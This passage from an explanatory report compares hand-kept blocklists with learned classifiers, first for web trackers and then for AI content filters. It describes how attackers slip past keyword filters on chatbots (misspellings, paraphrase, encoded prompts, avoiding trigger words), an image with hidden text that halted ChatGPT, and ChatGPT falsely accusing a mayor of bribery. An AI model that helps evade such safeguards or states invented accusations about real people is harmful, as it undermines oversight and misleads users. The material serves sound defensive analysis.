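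The researchers also attacked WebGraph's graph of the page. On each of 100 small or medium-sized pages, they let the tracker with the most blocked items add more items, reroute redirects and disguise identifiers. The tracker could query the classifier as often as it liked and keep whichever change worked best. By the time the graph had grown by 20%, an average of 52% of the tracker's blocked items were no longer blocked. Some changes also caused WebGraph to block harmless items, which broke something on 5 of the 21 pages that the reviewers could check.

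Siby and colleagues call this attacker unrealistic, since few companies could make unlimited queries and rebuild a page based on the answers. The result still shows that trackers can disguise their behaviour, though less easily than their addresses. Rerouting redirects and hiding identifiers worked better than adding items, but required trackers to coordinate with their partners. WebGraph also misses fingerprinting, in which a tracker recognises a device by its settings instead of storing an identifier.

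The experiments did not test the filter lists against the same attacks. WebGraph's advantage is probably greatest just after a tracker moves to a new domain, before an editor adds a rule for it. If a tracker has not moved, a correct rule always blocks it, while WebGraph sometimes misses it.

### The lists as the answer key

Both classifiers learned from filter lists, and the researchers then measured their accuracy against filter lists. A high score therefore shows that a classifier can imitate the lists, but it can't show that the classifier beats them. *After Decades of Web Tracker Detection, What's Next?* (Rieder, Raschke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 59 studies, calls this kind of evaluation circular.

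Suppose a page makes 500 requests and 100 of them go to trackers, but the lists block only 75 of those. This proportion is realistic, since *SST-Guard* cites earlier research in which lists missed over a quarter of trackers. A perfect detector would block all 100, but scored against the lists, it would appear to have made 25 mistakes, for an accuracy of 95%. A program that copied the lists, including their omissions, would score 100%. A score of 95% therefore doesn't show whether a detector is better or worse than the lists.

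The labels can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with tracking. Editors may allow a script that tracks people if blocking it would break a site, and a classifier trained on that decision learns to treat the script as harmless. Some of the lists used to train AdGraph also did not target trackers. EasyPrivacy supplied 11% of their combined 137,786 rules, while 28% came from a list against general website annoyances. Iqbal and colleagues also counted ads and trackers together.

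A fairer comparison needs someone to examine the items without relying on a list. Iqbal and colleagues did this for a sample of the images and scripts on which AdGraph and the lists disagreed:

| Items checked | Number | AdGraph right | Lists right | Mixed purpose or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that only AdGraph blocked | 282 | 132 | 129 | 21 |
| Scripts that only AdGraph blocked | 100 | 11 | 63 | 26 |
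| Images that only the lists blocked | 300 | 83 | 180 | 37 |
| Scripts that only the lists blocked | 100 | 22 | 55 | 23 |

The lists were right in 427 of the 782 cases and AdGraph in 248. AdGraph did correct some of the lists' errors. For example, it caught a tracking pixel on cbs.com that they had missed and allowed a harmless social media icon that they blocked. But it did about as well as the lists only on images that it blocked and they allowed, and it did especially badly on scripts. For many scripts, neither blocking nor allowing was right, because they combined tracking or advertising with something useful, such as a video player.

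The researchers concluded from these results that AdGraph's true accuracy was higher than 95.33%, since some of its apparent errors were correct. That doesn't follow, because they checked only the requests on which AdGraph and the lists disagreed. A classifier trained on the lists may have learned some of their mistakes, and those would have been counted as correct answers. To measure the true accuracy, someone would have to check a random sample of all the requests. The hand check does suggest that AdGraph is useful for finding errors in a list, provided that a person reviews what it finds.

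### Tests of blockers that people could install

*Block Me If You Can* (Merzdovnik, Huber and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches by testing finished products on more than 100,000 popular websites. The researchers ran Adblock Plus, Disconnect, Ghostery, uBlock Origin and Privacy Badger in parallel with a browser that had no blocker. The first four used lists. Privacy Badger learned from the sites it visited, so the researchers first trained it on the 1,000 most popular sites.

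They concluded that rule-based extensions outperformed learning-based ones. This is direct evidence in favour of lists, but Privacy Badger was the only learning-based tool in the test, and its developers wrote its test for tracking behaviour by hand, so the result is weak evidence about trained classifiers such as WebGraph. The amount of training may also have mattered, because a tracker used mainly on obscure sites might not have appeared often enough among the 1,000 training sites for Privacy Badger to block it.

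Lists also had trouble with obscure trackers. Merzdovnik and colleagues found that blocking tools could miss smaller third parties, and that no extension blocked every fingerprinting service. The researchers had to turn on blocking in Ghostery, which did not block trackers by default at the time, so its list would not have protected users who left the settings alone.

A bachelor's thesis covering 25,000 popular websites (Nibbeling, 2019) concluded instead that extensions that use algorithms have the advantage. But its counts of blocked requests and domains came from the extensions themselves, which may count differently, and a tool that blocks too much would score well. The thesis is therefore weaker evidence than the larger study, which recorded traffic separately and compared it with an unprotected browser. Both tests are also old, and the products have changed since.

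### What has reached users

Rieder and colleagues make a stronger claim for learned detection: "The core problem of tracker detection has been solved," because detectors have scored in the 80s and 90s for years. They also reran seven detectors with the original code and data, and every accuracy score came within three percentage points of the published one, which is good evidence that the results were reported honestly. But the scores mostly measure agreement with lists, and rerunning detectors on old data cannot show that they work on today's web.

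The survey's figures are a reason for caution. Of the 59 studies, 52 tested their detector only in the laboratory. Fourteen compared it with an earlier detector, and 14 considered how it affected people's browsing, for example by breaking pages or delaying them. About half at least discussed how trackers might evade detection, but only five, including the WebGraph study, set out a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do. Only eight studies tested a detector over time. Rieder and colleagues report that performance changes measurably in such tests, so a score from a single date can mislead.

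Few of the detectors in the survey have come close to everyday use. Researchers have built some as browser extensions, modified browsers or proxies (programs that sit between a browser and the internet), but have usually tested them in short experiments. Rieder and colleagues suggest that researchers have aimed for higher scores, while a working blocker also has to be light, easy to maintain and easy to understand. Filter lists already have those qualities, and browsers and extensions support them.

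AdGraph was fast enough for everyday use, and loaded pages faster than Adblock Plus on 78% of the sites tested, but it needed changes deep inside the browser. When the researchers tried to reproduce it using only what an extension can observe, the share of listed items it caught fell by 16%. A browser maker could build in the full system, but an independent extension developer would have to accept the weaker version.

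Siby and colleagues propose running WebGraph on a large crawl and using the results to update filter lists, rather than running it in people's browsers, because extracting the features takes about 15 seconds per site. They estimate that 10,000 sites would take about 17 hours on seven machines. Rieder and colleagues favour a similar combination, in which a list handles familiar cases efficiently and a learned detector suggests new rules or classifies the unclear cases.

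However, turning WebGraph's findings into rules loses some of its robustness. The crawl may detect a disguised tracker by its behaviour, but the resulting rule can only block the address the tracker used at the time, and the tracker may have moved before people's blockers download the rule.

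## Why did Privacy Badger stop learning in the browser and ship a list?

Privacy Badger already works roughly as WebGraph recommends. A crawler looks for tracking behaviour on popular websites, and users receive a list of the tracking domains it finds. The extension originally detected trackers in each user's browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) turned that off by default in 2020, after security researchers at Google showed that websites could identify users from what their blocker had learned.

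### From no list to a starter list

The first versions of Privacy Badger came without a list of known trackers. As a person browsed, the extension blocked any outside domain it detected tracking on three sites. It looked for cookies that identified the user, identifiers in local storage (another place where sites keep data in the browser), and canvas fingerprinting, in which a script makes the browser draw a hidden image and recognises the device from tiny differences in the result.

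A new user therefore had no protection on the first few sites, and EFF says this made some people think the extension wasn't working. Each copy also had to discover the same common trackers for itself. In 2018 EFF introduced Badger Sett, a program that visits a few thousand popular sites in a real browser and saves what Privacy Badger learns there. New copies came with the resulting list and kept learning from their users' browsing. Existing users didn't receive later versions of the list unless they reset their own.

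EFF announced this change in *Giving Privacy Badger a Jump Start*, which still presented Privacy Badger as an alternative to blocklists. EFF complained that hand-assembled lists go out of date quickly and depend on someone knowing about each tracking domain. It also said that the companies behind some blockers took money to favour certain trackers.

### How a personal blocklist can identify its user

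Apple's Safari browser had a similar feature called Intelligent Tracking Prevention, which counted how many sites loaded content from each outside domain. Janc, Kotowicz and colleagues found in *Information Leaks via Safari's Intelligent Tracking Prevention* that Safari put a domain on its list once three sites had loaded content from it. Safari still loaded content from listed domains, but it withheld their cookies and shortened the referrer, the part of a request that tells a server which page it came from.

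Each person's list depended on the sites they had visited. Any website could add domains to the list and then find out which domains were on it, so a tracker could use the list to store an identifier:

1. The tracker sets up 32 domains and picks a random number for the visitor, written as 32 binary digits.
2. For every 1 in the number, it loads something from the matching domain on three other sites that it controls, so Safari lists that domain. It leaves the domains for the 0s alone.
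3. When the same person visits another site that carries the tracker's code, the code sends a request to each of the 32 domains. Safari treats the listed ones differently, so the tracker can read the number back.

Thirty-two binary digits allow about 4.3 billion different numbers. The identifier worked without a cookie and lasted until the person cleared their browsing history.

Websites could also learn about someone's browsing history by checking whether other companies' domains were on the list. The researchers tested this by sending requests from a page with an address about 16,000 characters long. Most servers reject requests with a referrer that long, but Safari shortened the referrer for domains on the list, so their content loaded normally. The method worked on all of the more than 100 domains they tested. Finding agora.pl on the list, for example, suggested that the person read Polish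 news sites.

An attacker could even detect a single earlier visit. Suppose only one website loads its images from a certain domain. If Safari lists that domain after the attacker loads something from it on just two more sites, the person must already have visited that website. The attacker could also get a legitimate domain listed, so that Safari withheld its cookies and broke a service that relied on them.

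Google's researchers told EFF in February 2020 that Privacy Badger was open to the same kind of attack. Websites can easily detect blocked requests, so a tracker could make a user's copy of the extension block a unique combination of domains and later check which ones failed to load.

They had also found a more serious flaw in a test that EFF added in July 2019 to catch sites passing identifiers to trackers. The test compared the visited site's cookies with the addresses of outgoing requests. In some circumstances, an attacker could use it to extract the contents of a cookie by making thousands of requests to domains the attacker controlled. EFF immediately removed the test from users' browsers.

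### Apple and EFF chose different remedies

Janc and colleagues suggested two ways to remove the differences between users that made these attacks possible. Safari could give every user the same list, which might make the feature less effective, or apply the restrictions to every domain, which might break websites.

Apple mostly chose to restrict every domain. In December 2019 it shortened the referrer on all requests to other sites, as explained in *Preventing Tracking Prevention Tracking* by WebKit, the project that develops Safari's browser engine. In March 2020 it began blocking all third-party cookies by default. According to WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*, cookie blocking then no longer revealed what Safari had learned. Safari kept its classifier to detect other kinds of tracking.

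EFF could not easily do the same, because Privacy Badger blocks whole requests, and blocking every request to an outside domain would leave many pages without images, videos or working forms. Instead, EFF gave every user the same list. PortSwigger, a web security company, reported that EFF announced the change on 7 October 2020. By default, Privacy Badger no longer learns from its user's browsing, and each new list from Badger Sett replaces the old one.

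EFF said it had seen no evidence of anyone using these attacks against Privacy Badger users. It also argued that the attacks would be less reliable and more noticeable than the fingerprinting methods trackers already had. It still turned local learning off by default because it didn't want to expose people to the risk without their agreement. Users can turn it back on.

Janc told PortSwigger that any browser that changes its behaviour based on locally gathered data will run into trouble if websites can observe the change.

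### What users gain and lose from a shared list

In local learning, a blocker gathers evidence on the user's device and acts on it there, while in central learning the developers gather evidence on their own machines and send everyone the result as a list. Both can use the same test for tracking. In 2020, Privacy Badger kept its three-site rule but applied it to browsing on the developers' machines instead of each user's.

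A website can still see that Privacy Badger has blocked a request, but under the default settings it can't add to the list or use the list to tell one user from another. Central learning also allows tests that would be unsafe or slow on a user's device. EFF kept the flawed cookie test in Badger Sett, where it exposes no one's private information. In 2023 EFF introduced Badger Swarm, which splits a large scan among many machines working at once. The list grew from about 300 domains in late 2018 to more than 2,000 in 2023, including a jump from under 1,200 to over 1,800 that January.

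A shared list is also easier to inspect and repair. Badger Sett's code is public, and EFF's *badger sett* describes a daily scan that saves its findings to a file in the project's repository. When everyone has the same list, developers can reproduce a user's problem and fix it for all users at once. Local learning can cause faults that other users never see. For example, according to the release notes on Mozilla's add-ons site, an update in May 2024 restored access to sites protected by Cloudflare, an internet security company, for people who had turned local learning on.

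People still make some of the decisions. According to Privacy Badger's FAQ, what counts as a tracker depends entirely on a domain's behaviour, but EFF also maintains a "yellowlist" of tracking domains that many sites need to work. Privacy Badger loads content from these domains but tries to block their cookies. The first yellowlist came from a research project, and EFF adjusts it when users report problems. Like EasyList's exception rules, the yellowlist reduces blocking to avoid breaking sites.

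A company that wants to get off EasyList appeals to an editor. It can get off Privacy Badger's list by no longer tracking people who have asked it not to, because the next scan will then find nothing to report. It can also publish a promise to follow EFF's Do Not Track policy at a set address on its domain, and most copies of Privacy Badger will recognise the promise the next time they encounter the domain.

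The main loss is protection against rare trackers. The example schedule in Badger Sett's instructions scans 6,000 popular sites a day and skips government, military and university addresses. If a tracker appears on 1 in 1,000 sites, such a scan will find it on about six, which is probably enough for the three-site rule. If it appears on 1 in 5,000, the scan will find it on only one or two. The scan can also miss a tracker that is common in one country or on one kind of site, if those sites are not popular enough to be scanned. Local learning would soon have caught that tracker for a person who reads those sites every day.

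EFF acknowledged this in 2020 and advised people who often visit less popular sites to consider turning local learning back on. It also said it would extend Badger Sett beyond sites centred on the United States. EFF believed the shared list already provided most of Privacy Badger's protection but gave no figure. That is plausible, since a small set of rules also does most of the blocking in other filter lists. But people who browse mostly obscure or local sites probably lost more protection than the average user.

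Central learning also takes longer to respond when a tracker moves to a new domain. A copy of Privacy Badger with local learning can block the domain as soon as it sees the tracker on three sites. Under the default settings, users have to wait for a scan to find the domain and for an update to deliver the new list. Privacy Badger's list can therefore go out of date, which was EFF's old complaint about blocklists, although the daily scan doesn't depend on anyone reporting the tracker.

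EFF evidently considers this a good trade, because it has kept the arrangement for six years. In October 2026 EFF (2026) released Privacy Badger for Safari on Macs and said the tool had more than 4 million users in total. In 2020 EFF said it would look into letting users share what their copies had learned without giving up their privacy, which could restore blocking of some of the rare trackers.

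### Writing rules by trial and error

Badger Sett needs only a domain name for each entry, but EasyList's editors often write narrower rules and check that each one leaves the page working. *AutoFR* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2023) automated that process for ads. It reports that people who work on ad blocking doubt that trained models could replace the lists, because they worry about speed, reliability and how to explain the models' decisions. AutoFR instead produces ordinary rules that an editor can read.

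The program visits a site ten times and records how the page loads, including which request leads to which ad, image or piece of text. It then proposes rules based on the requests and calculates what each would remove. Every trial earns a reward:

- A rule that blocks no ads gets −1.
- A rule that blocks some ads but breaks too much of the page gets 0.
- A rule that blocks ads and keeps breakage within the limit gets the share of ads it blocked.

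Breakage here is the average of the share of images and the share of text that disappear. Suppose a page has 5 ads and 40 ordinary images. A rule that removes 4 ads and 2 images, but no text, causes 2.5% breakage. That is within the researchers' 10% limit, so the rule scores 0.8. A rule that removes all the ads and half the images causes 25% breakage and scores 0, so AutoFR tries narrower versions, such as one that blocks only a single subdomain or folder. It spends more of its trials on rules that have scored well, but occasionally tests the others.

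Testing every rule on the live site would have taken about 13 hours per site. Using the recorded visits cut this to between 1.6 and 9 minutes. The researchers then tried the finished rules on real websites:

| | AutoFR | EasyList |
|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked on the sites AutoFR wrote rules for | 86% | 87% |
| Share of those sites with at least 95% of ads blocked and at most 5% breakage | 74% | 79% |
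| Ads blocked on new sites, ranked 5,000 to 10,000 | 80% | 86% |

AutoFR did this with 361 rules and, unlike AdGraph and WebGraph, without learning from any filter list, so it avoids the circular evaluation that makes those classifiers' scores hard to interpret. However, its results depend on another program, Ad Highlighter, which recognises ads by the small logos that label them as advertising. AutoFR misses ads without these logos, and so would an automatic count based on Ad Highlighter. The researchers therefore inspected 272 sites by eye and found that AutoFR's rules blocked all the ads without breakage on 85% of them. On 3% of the sites, they also found breakage that the program had not detected, such as a page that no longer scrolled.

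The comparison on new sites was harder for AutoFR because it writes each rule for one site. If a site uses Amazon's CloudFront hosting service only for ads and tracking, AutoFR can block all of cloudfront.net there, but the same rule would break other sites. EasyList has 15 narrower rules for CloudFront. When the researchers applied all of AutoFR's rules everywhere, they blocked only 72% of ads on the new sites. Keeping just the rules that AutoFR had produced for at least three sites, the same minimum Privacy Badger uses, raised this to 80%.

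The share of ads that the rules blocked on their original sites also fell, from 86% to 78% after six months. Le and colleagues emphasise that only 6% of the sites needed new rules, which AutoFR could write in under two minutes each on average. An editor would still have to decide when to run AutoFR again and whether to publish its rules.

AutoFR can't do the same for trackers, because its reward depends on an ad disappearing and most trackers are invisible. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026) uses another method, aimed at tracking that runs under the visited site's own name, which ordinary domain rules miss. The researchers looked for combinations of labels that often appear together in the addresses of tracking requests and automatically turned them into 181 rules in Adblock Plus's format. The rules caught 63% of a test set of tracking requests, none of which EasyList or EasyPrivacy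 had flagged. They also matched 3% of other requests, which could break pages if browsers blocked them. A tracker could probably escape these rules by renaming the labels, but borrowing a new domain name wouldn't be enough.

Researchers in other areas of security have started using language models to write rules. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) has a model draft rules for spotting harmful software, check them against its own analysis, and merge the ones that overlap. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) generates rules for detecting network intrusions directly from recordings of malicious traffic. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared a model's rules for catching malicious email with rules written by people. The model's rules tended to find fewer messages, which the researchers attribute to its being designed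 to work from one malicious email at a time. EasyList's editors face a similar problem when a user reports a single page.

### Predicting which rules will break a site

Editors usually find out that a rule breaks pages only after it has reached millions of people. In *Blocked or Broken?*, Smith, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict breakage beforehand, using examples from EasyList's history. EasyList's editors mark a change "P:" if it repairs a broken page and "A:" if it blocks something new, and they usually name the page concerned. Reversing a "P:" change gave an example of a change that breaks a page, and the "A:" changes gave examples that presumably did no harm.

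The researchers loaded each page with and without the change and recorded what its scripts, requests and page elements did. They collected 2,662 examples and used the 1,966 in which the change had a measurable effect. Of these, 1,011 were broken pages. The classifier scored each example on 433 features. Useful features included how many further scripts a blocked script would have loaded and how much of the page it would have built.

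The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.88, so it would rank a broken page as riskier than a working one 88% of the time. Its accuracy averaged 81% over ten rounds of testing, ranging from 72% to 89%. Always guessing "broken" would have been right about 51% of the time.

Those results come from a set in which half the pages were broken. In practice, most pages that a rule affects probably still work, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose a new rule affects 10,000 pages and breaks 100 of them. If the classifier is right 81% of the time on both kinds of page, it will flag 81 of the broken pages along with 1,881 that work. Such warnings alone wouldn't justify rejecting a rule, but an editor could use the scores to decide which pages to check first.

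The classifier also learned only from breakage that someone had noticed and an editor had fixed, and many faults on EasyList went unreported for weeks. It monitored each page as it loaded but didn't click on anything, so it could miss a button that had stopped working. *SINBAD* (El Hajj Chehade, Siby and Troncoso, 2024) addressed this by identifying the parts of a page that users are likely to care about and interacting with those first. Its detector learned from breakage that users had reported in forums and improved accuracy by 20% over the best earlier system. It also analyses a page in sections, which helps an editor find the rule that caused the damage.

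## Where are fixed lists still used to filter AI systems, and where do they fail?

Companies that sell access to language models often offer a filter that combines a classifier for broad kinds of harm with a word list that each customer fills in. Microsoft tells users of Azure AI Content Safety, its filtering service, that the default classifiers are enough for most purposes and that blocklists are for terms specific to their business. A Chinese national standard gives keyword lists a larger role. Lists work well for blocking things with fixed names, but poorly for things people can express in other ways.

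### What companies put on their lists

Azure AI Content Safety accepts up to 10,000 terms across all of a customer's lists, and each term can be up to 128 characters long. Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, has a similar filter that holds up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, according to Amazon's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. The filter looks for exact matches in prompts, answers or both. Some jailbreaks run to several paragraphs, so a Bedrock customer could list only a telltale phrase from one of them.

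AWS suggests using the filter for profanity, offensive words and the names of competitors or products. In a demonstration on its news blog, AWS adds the made-up name "CompetitorY" to the list, and Bedrock then blocks a question about that company's features. Exact matching suits competitor names like this one because the customer knows the name in advance, the name has no other meaning, and few users have any reason to disguise it. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes separate filters for broad categories such as hate and insults.

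Both companies also supply a ready-made list of profanities. Microsoft's is in English, and AWS says it continually updates its own.

Lists have some practical advantages over classifiers. A new entry takes effect within minutes, without retraining, and searching an answer for listed words takes very little computation compared with running a language model.

With a list, an application can also show a person exactly what triggered a block. Azure's reply includes the name of the list and the entry that matched, and Bedrock's includes the matching word, according to AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord*. The person can then rephrase the request or complain about the entry. They would learn much less about what to change from a classifier's score for "violence".

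Bedrock customers can set an entry to report matches without blocking them, which lets them see how often a word appears in ordinary conversations before they ban it. Such a trial would be useful for "bleed", one of the entries in Microsoft's instructions. The sample text uses the word in a threat to beat someone, but the entry would also match a question about why gums bleed. A classifier trained to detect violence should recognise the threat without anyone listing the word.

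### One rule, three leaks and two mistakes

Suppose a bakery's chatbot must not reveal that the secret ingredient in its buns is cardamom. The bakery adds one rule, which blocks any answer containing the word "cardamom", with or without a capital letter:

| Answer | Reveals the secret? | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| "We flavour the buns with cardamon." | Yes | No |
| "It's the spice in the little green pods that people put in chai." | Yes | No |
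| "The ingredient is c-a-r-d-a-m-o-m." | Yes | No |
| "Cardamom belongs to the ginger family." | No | Yes |
| "Sorry, we don't sell cardamom tea." | No | Yes |

The first and third leaks are easy to fix. The bakery can add the common misspelling, and a text pattern can allow for hyphens between the letters. The second leak is harder to fix because no list can hold every description of cardamom, and a ban on "green pods" would also block answers about peas. A user who wanted the secret ingredient could ask the chatbot to describe it without naming it.

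Fixing the wrongful blocks also creates new errors. An exception for "cardamom tea" would unblock the last answer, but it would also let through "The buns taste of the same spice as cardamom tea." To sort all five answers correctly, a filter has to work out whether a sentence identifies the ingredient in the buns. A classifier can at least attempt that, although it will make mistakes too.

The bakery would make matters worse if it also applied the rule to prompts, because a customer allergic to cardamom couldn't ask about it.

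### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name David Mayer. Any prompt containing the name ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops an answer before it reaches the user. The names did not cause errors in OpenAI's services for developers, so the filter was evidently part of the ChatGPT application, not the model.

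According to Ars Technica, the first name on the list was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had been in prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A quick way to do this is to block every answer that contains his name, since developers can't predict every false claim a model might invent about him.

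Blocking a man's name also stops every true answer about him and every answer about anyone else with that name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not get help sorting a class list. The filter was also easy to avoid. ChatGPT wrote "David Meyer" and other spellings when IFLScience asked for them.

The rule also gave attackers a way to interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica suggested that website owners could add a listed name to a page to stop ChatGPT from reading the page. Attackers could similarly misuse Safari's tracking protection by getting a legitimate domain listed.

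A fixed list makes it possible to explain why a response was blocked, but OpenAI told users little. They saw only "I'm unable to produce a response" or a general error message. OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake, and Deccan Herald reported that the tool had done so to protect someone's privacy. OpenAI removed the block about a week after the first questions appeared on Reddit, but the chatbot still stopped at the other names. The company declined to discuss the circumstances, and the mistaken block may have been in place for much longer than that week.

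### China's standard and its 10,000 keywords

China's national standard for generative AI services is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped to draft it. It builds on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee. Both set out how large a provider's keyword library should be and how often the provider should update it:

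| | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of the keyword library | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Minimum frequency of updates | Weekly | Weekly |
| Status of those two figures | Recommendations | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Risks the keywords should cover | 17 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
| Risks the classifiers should cover | All 31 | All 31 |
| When to suspend a user or take similar action | After three harmful inputs in a row or five in a day | After a number of harmful inputs that the provider sets |

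The two figures are less binding than they look. Under the 2024 document, a provider that ignored a recommendation could still receive a full pass. The Chinese text of the current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T45654—2025* (2025), labels the appendix containing the figures as informative. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

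Using keywords in some form is closer to an obligation. The main text says that providers "shall" check what users type with keywords, classification models and other means, which most naturally means that a provider needs both a list and a classifier. But the appendix for assessors mentions the two only as examples of suitable methods, so an assessor might accept something else. For models that run on a user's own device, the main text requires "technologies such as keyword libraries" to check the answers and does not mention classifiers. One likely reason is that a phone has little computing power to spare for a second model.

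Of the 17 risks assigned to keywords, eight are kinds of content that the authorities consider contrary to "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, terrorism and pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The library should have at least 200 keywords for each of the first eight and 100 for each of the other nine. These minimums total 2,500, and providers can choose how to distribute the remaining 7,500.

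The other 14 risks include breaches of copyright, invasions of privacy and inaccurate medical information. Few of these can be identified by particular words. A wrong answer about the dose of a medicine, for example, may differ from the right one by a single digit. This is probably why only the classifiers are expected to cover these risks under the standard.

A minimum of 10,000 keywords is large for this kind of filter. It equals the maximum that Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock's custom word filter allow, though it is much smaller than EasyList.

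The required weekly update is infrequent compared with EasyList, which changes many times a day. The standard also sets no minimum number of changes, so a provider could comply by replacing one keyword a week. A new code word could circulate for up to seven days before the next scheduled update, and for longer if no one at the company had noticed it. Providers must also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints, but the standard does not specify how many hours the upkeep takes.

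Repeated harmful inputs can lead to suspension under these rules, so a user could be suspended because of wrongful matches. A history student who asked five questions about terrorism in one day might reach the 2024 document's limit if the provider counted every keyword match as harmful. The current standard lets the provider set the limit, so a careful provider could have a person or a classifier check matches before counting them.

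The standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation includes a test for excessive caution. Assessors use at least 300 questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. But the standard describes this as a test of the model's own refusals. If a provider ran it with the keyword filter switched off, the result would not show how many harmless questions the filter blocks.

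Providers can also use keywords to test the answers. A provider checks at least 1,000 answers by hand and another 1,000 with tools such as keywords or classifiers, and at least 90% must pass each check. A keyword check alone would approve harmful answers that avoided the listed words, but the check by hand provides some protection against this.

### How often a keyword gives the right verdict

In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) labelled 1,440 answers from language models as harmful or safe, then compared several automatic methods of making the same judgement. The keyword method was the reverse of a blocklist, because it treated an answer as harmful if it contained none of the phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

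Only about 60% of the answers this method flagged were harmful. This share, called precision, was the lowest of any method in the comparison. Three language models acting as judges did better. Each found almost all the harmful answers, but one of them, Alibaba's Qwen, also flagged many safe ones, and its precision was roughly 80%. When Yang counted an answer as harmful only if all three models flagged it, precision rose to nearly 100%, but this requires running three models on every answer.

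Yang blames the keyword method's poor results on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may write that a request is "illegal" or "unethical" and then help anyway. Both words were on the list of refusal phrases, along with common ones such as "never" and "is not". About 80% of the harmful answers that Yang analysed contained at least one listed phrase, so the method would have marked those answers as safe.

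That explains why the method missed harmful answers, but not why it had low precision, meaning that many of the answers it flagged were safe. It flagged a safe answer only when the answer contained none of the listed phrases. For example, a model may have refused in unexpected words or changed the subject.

The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to filters that look for banned words, because those filters search for different words and a match means the opposite. But both methods rely on words that can appear in both harmful and harmless text. Precision would be much lower for both the keywords and the individual models on ordinary traffic, where harm is rare.

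### Using a list to choose what to inspect

A keyword match can also prompt a closer look instead of a block, as in the filter Muhaimin and Mastorakis (2025) built in *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves*. Software selected 550 words from a collection of 14,500 harmful prompts by measuring how well each word separated harmful prompts from safe ones. The list includes "bomb", "revenge" and "shooting". The words were learned from data, but the result is an ordinary list that anyone can read. The researchers generated it once and have no procedure for updating it.

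Their filter also looks for text that someone may have encoded to hide a request. One pattern matches strings of eight or more characters made up only of digits and the letters A to F, the characters used in hexadecimal numbers. It would catch some disguised prompts but also match the date 20260314 and Fabaceae, the botanical name of the bean family. Another pattern, for a different encoding, matches any unbroken run of 20 letters or digits, including the word "uncharacteristically".

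Such loose patterns are tolerable here because a match only marks the prompt for further analysis instead of blocking it. That analysis includes a classifier that labels the prompt safe or malicious. Even a malicious label doesn't lead to an automatic refusal. The program gives the language model summaries of research on attacks to use when responding. Muhaimin and Mastorakis chose this approach because people use alarming words for innocent reasons, and because a model can often give a safe answer to a suspicious question. They report that all the stages together detected 98.71% of malicious prompts, which doesn't show how many the word list would catch alone.

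Azure AI Content Safety can use a list in the opposite way. If a customer chooses, a match ends the check at once, and the classifiers examine only the text that matched nothing. The two arrangements have very different effects. Take again a service with 10 million prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and a classifier with a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose a broad word list matches 80% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones:

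| Arrangement | Prompts the classifier reads | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 10,000,000 | 950 | 9,999 |
| Classifier reads only the prompts that match the list | 500,750 | 760 | 500 |
| List blocks its matches, and the classifier reads the rest | 9,499,250 | 990 | 509,449 |

Using the list to select prompts for inspection cuts the classifier's work by 95% and avoids most of the wrongful blocks, but lets through 190 more harmful prompts a day. Blocking every match catches the most harm but causes half a million wrongful blocks. Blocking this way makes sense only for a narrow list that almost never matches harmless text, such as a list of competitors' names.

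The true number of wrongful blocks is probably higher than the 500 in the middle row. The calculation assumes that the list and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, but both are likely to flag a harmless prompt containing "bomb". The number of correct blocks may also fall below 760 if attackers work out which words trigger an inspection and avoid them, because their prompts would then never reach the classifier. A provider can watch for this by also sending the classifier a random sample of the prompts that matched nothing on the list.

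## How do learned filters for language models work?

Keyword filters can't distinguish a student's question about toxic chemicals from an attacker's, so AI companies train models to judge what a user is requesting and what an answer would help someone do. People still have to write down what the filter should block. Some developers turn that text into training examples before deploying the filter, while others use a model that reads the text each time it makes a judgment.

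### From written categories to a trained filter

Anthropic's researchers explain how they turn written categories into a filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The name comes from the "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The method has six steps:

1. **Write the categories.** In an example for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed ones include school chemistry, common medications and making a sandwich. They also include making a fake ID, because this particular filter should ignore crimes that don't involve chemical weapons.
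2. **Generate examples.** A language model without refusal training writes prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
3. **Vary the examples.** Software translates and paraphrases them and applies known jailbreak techniques, which gives the classifier practice with disguised requests.
4. **Train the classifiers.** The researchers train one language model to score prompts and another to score answers. They add ordinary harmless text to reduce wrongful blocks.
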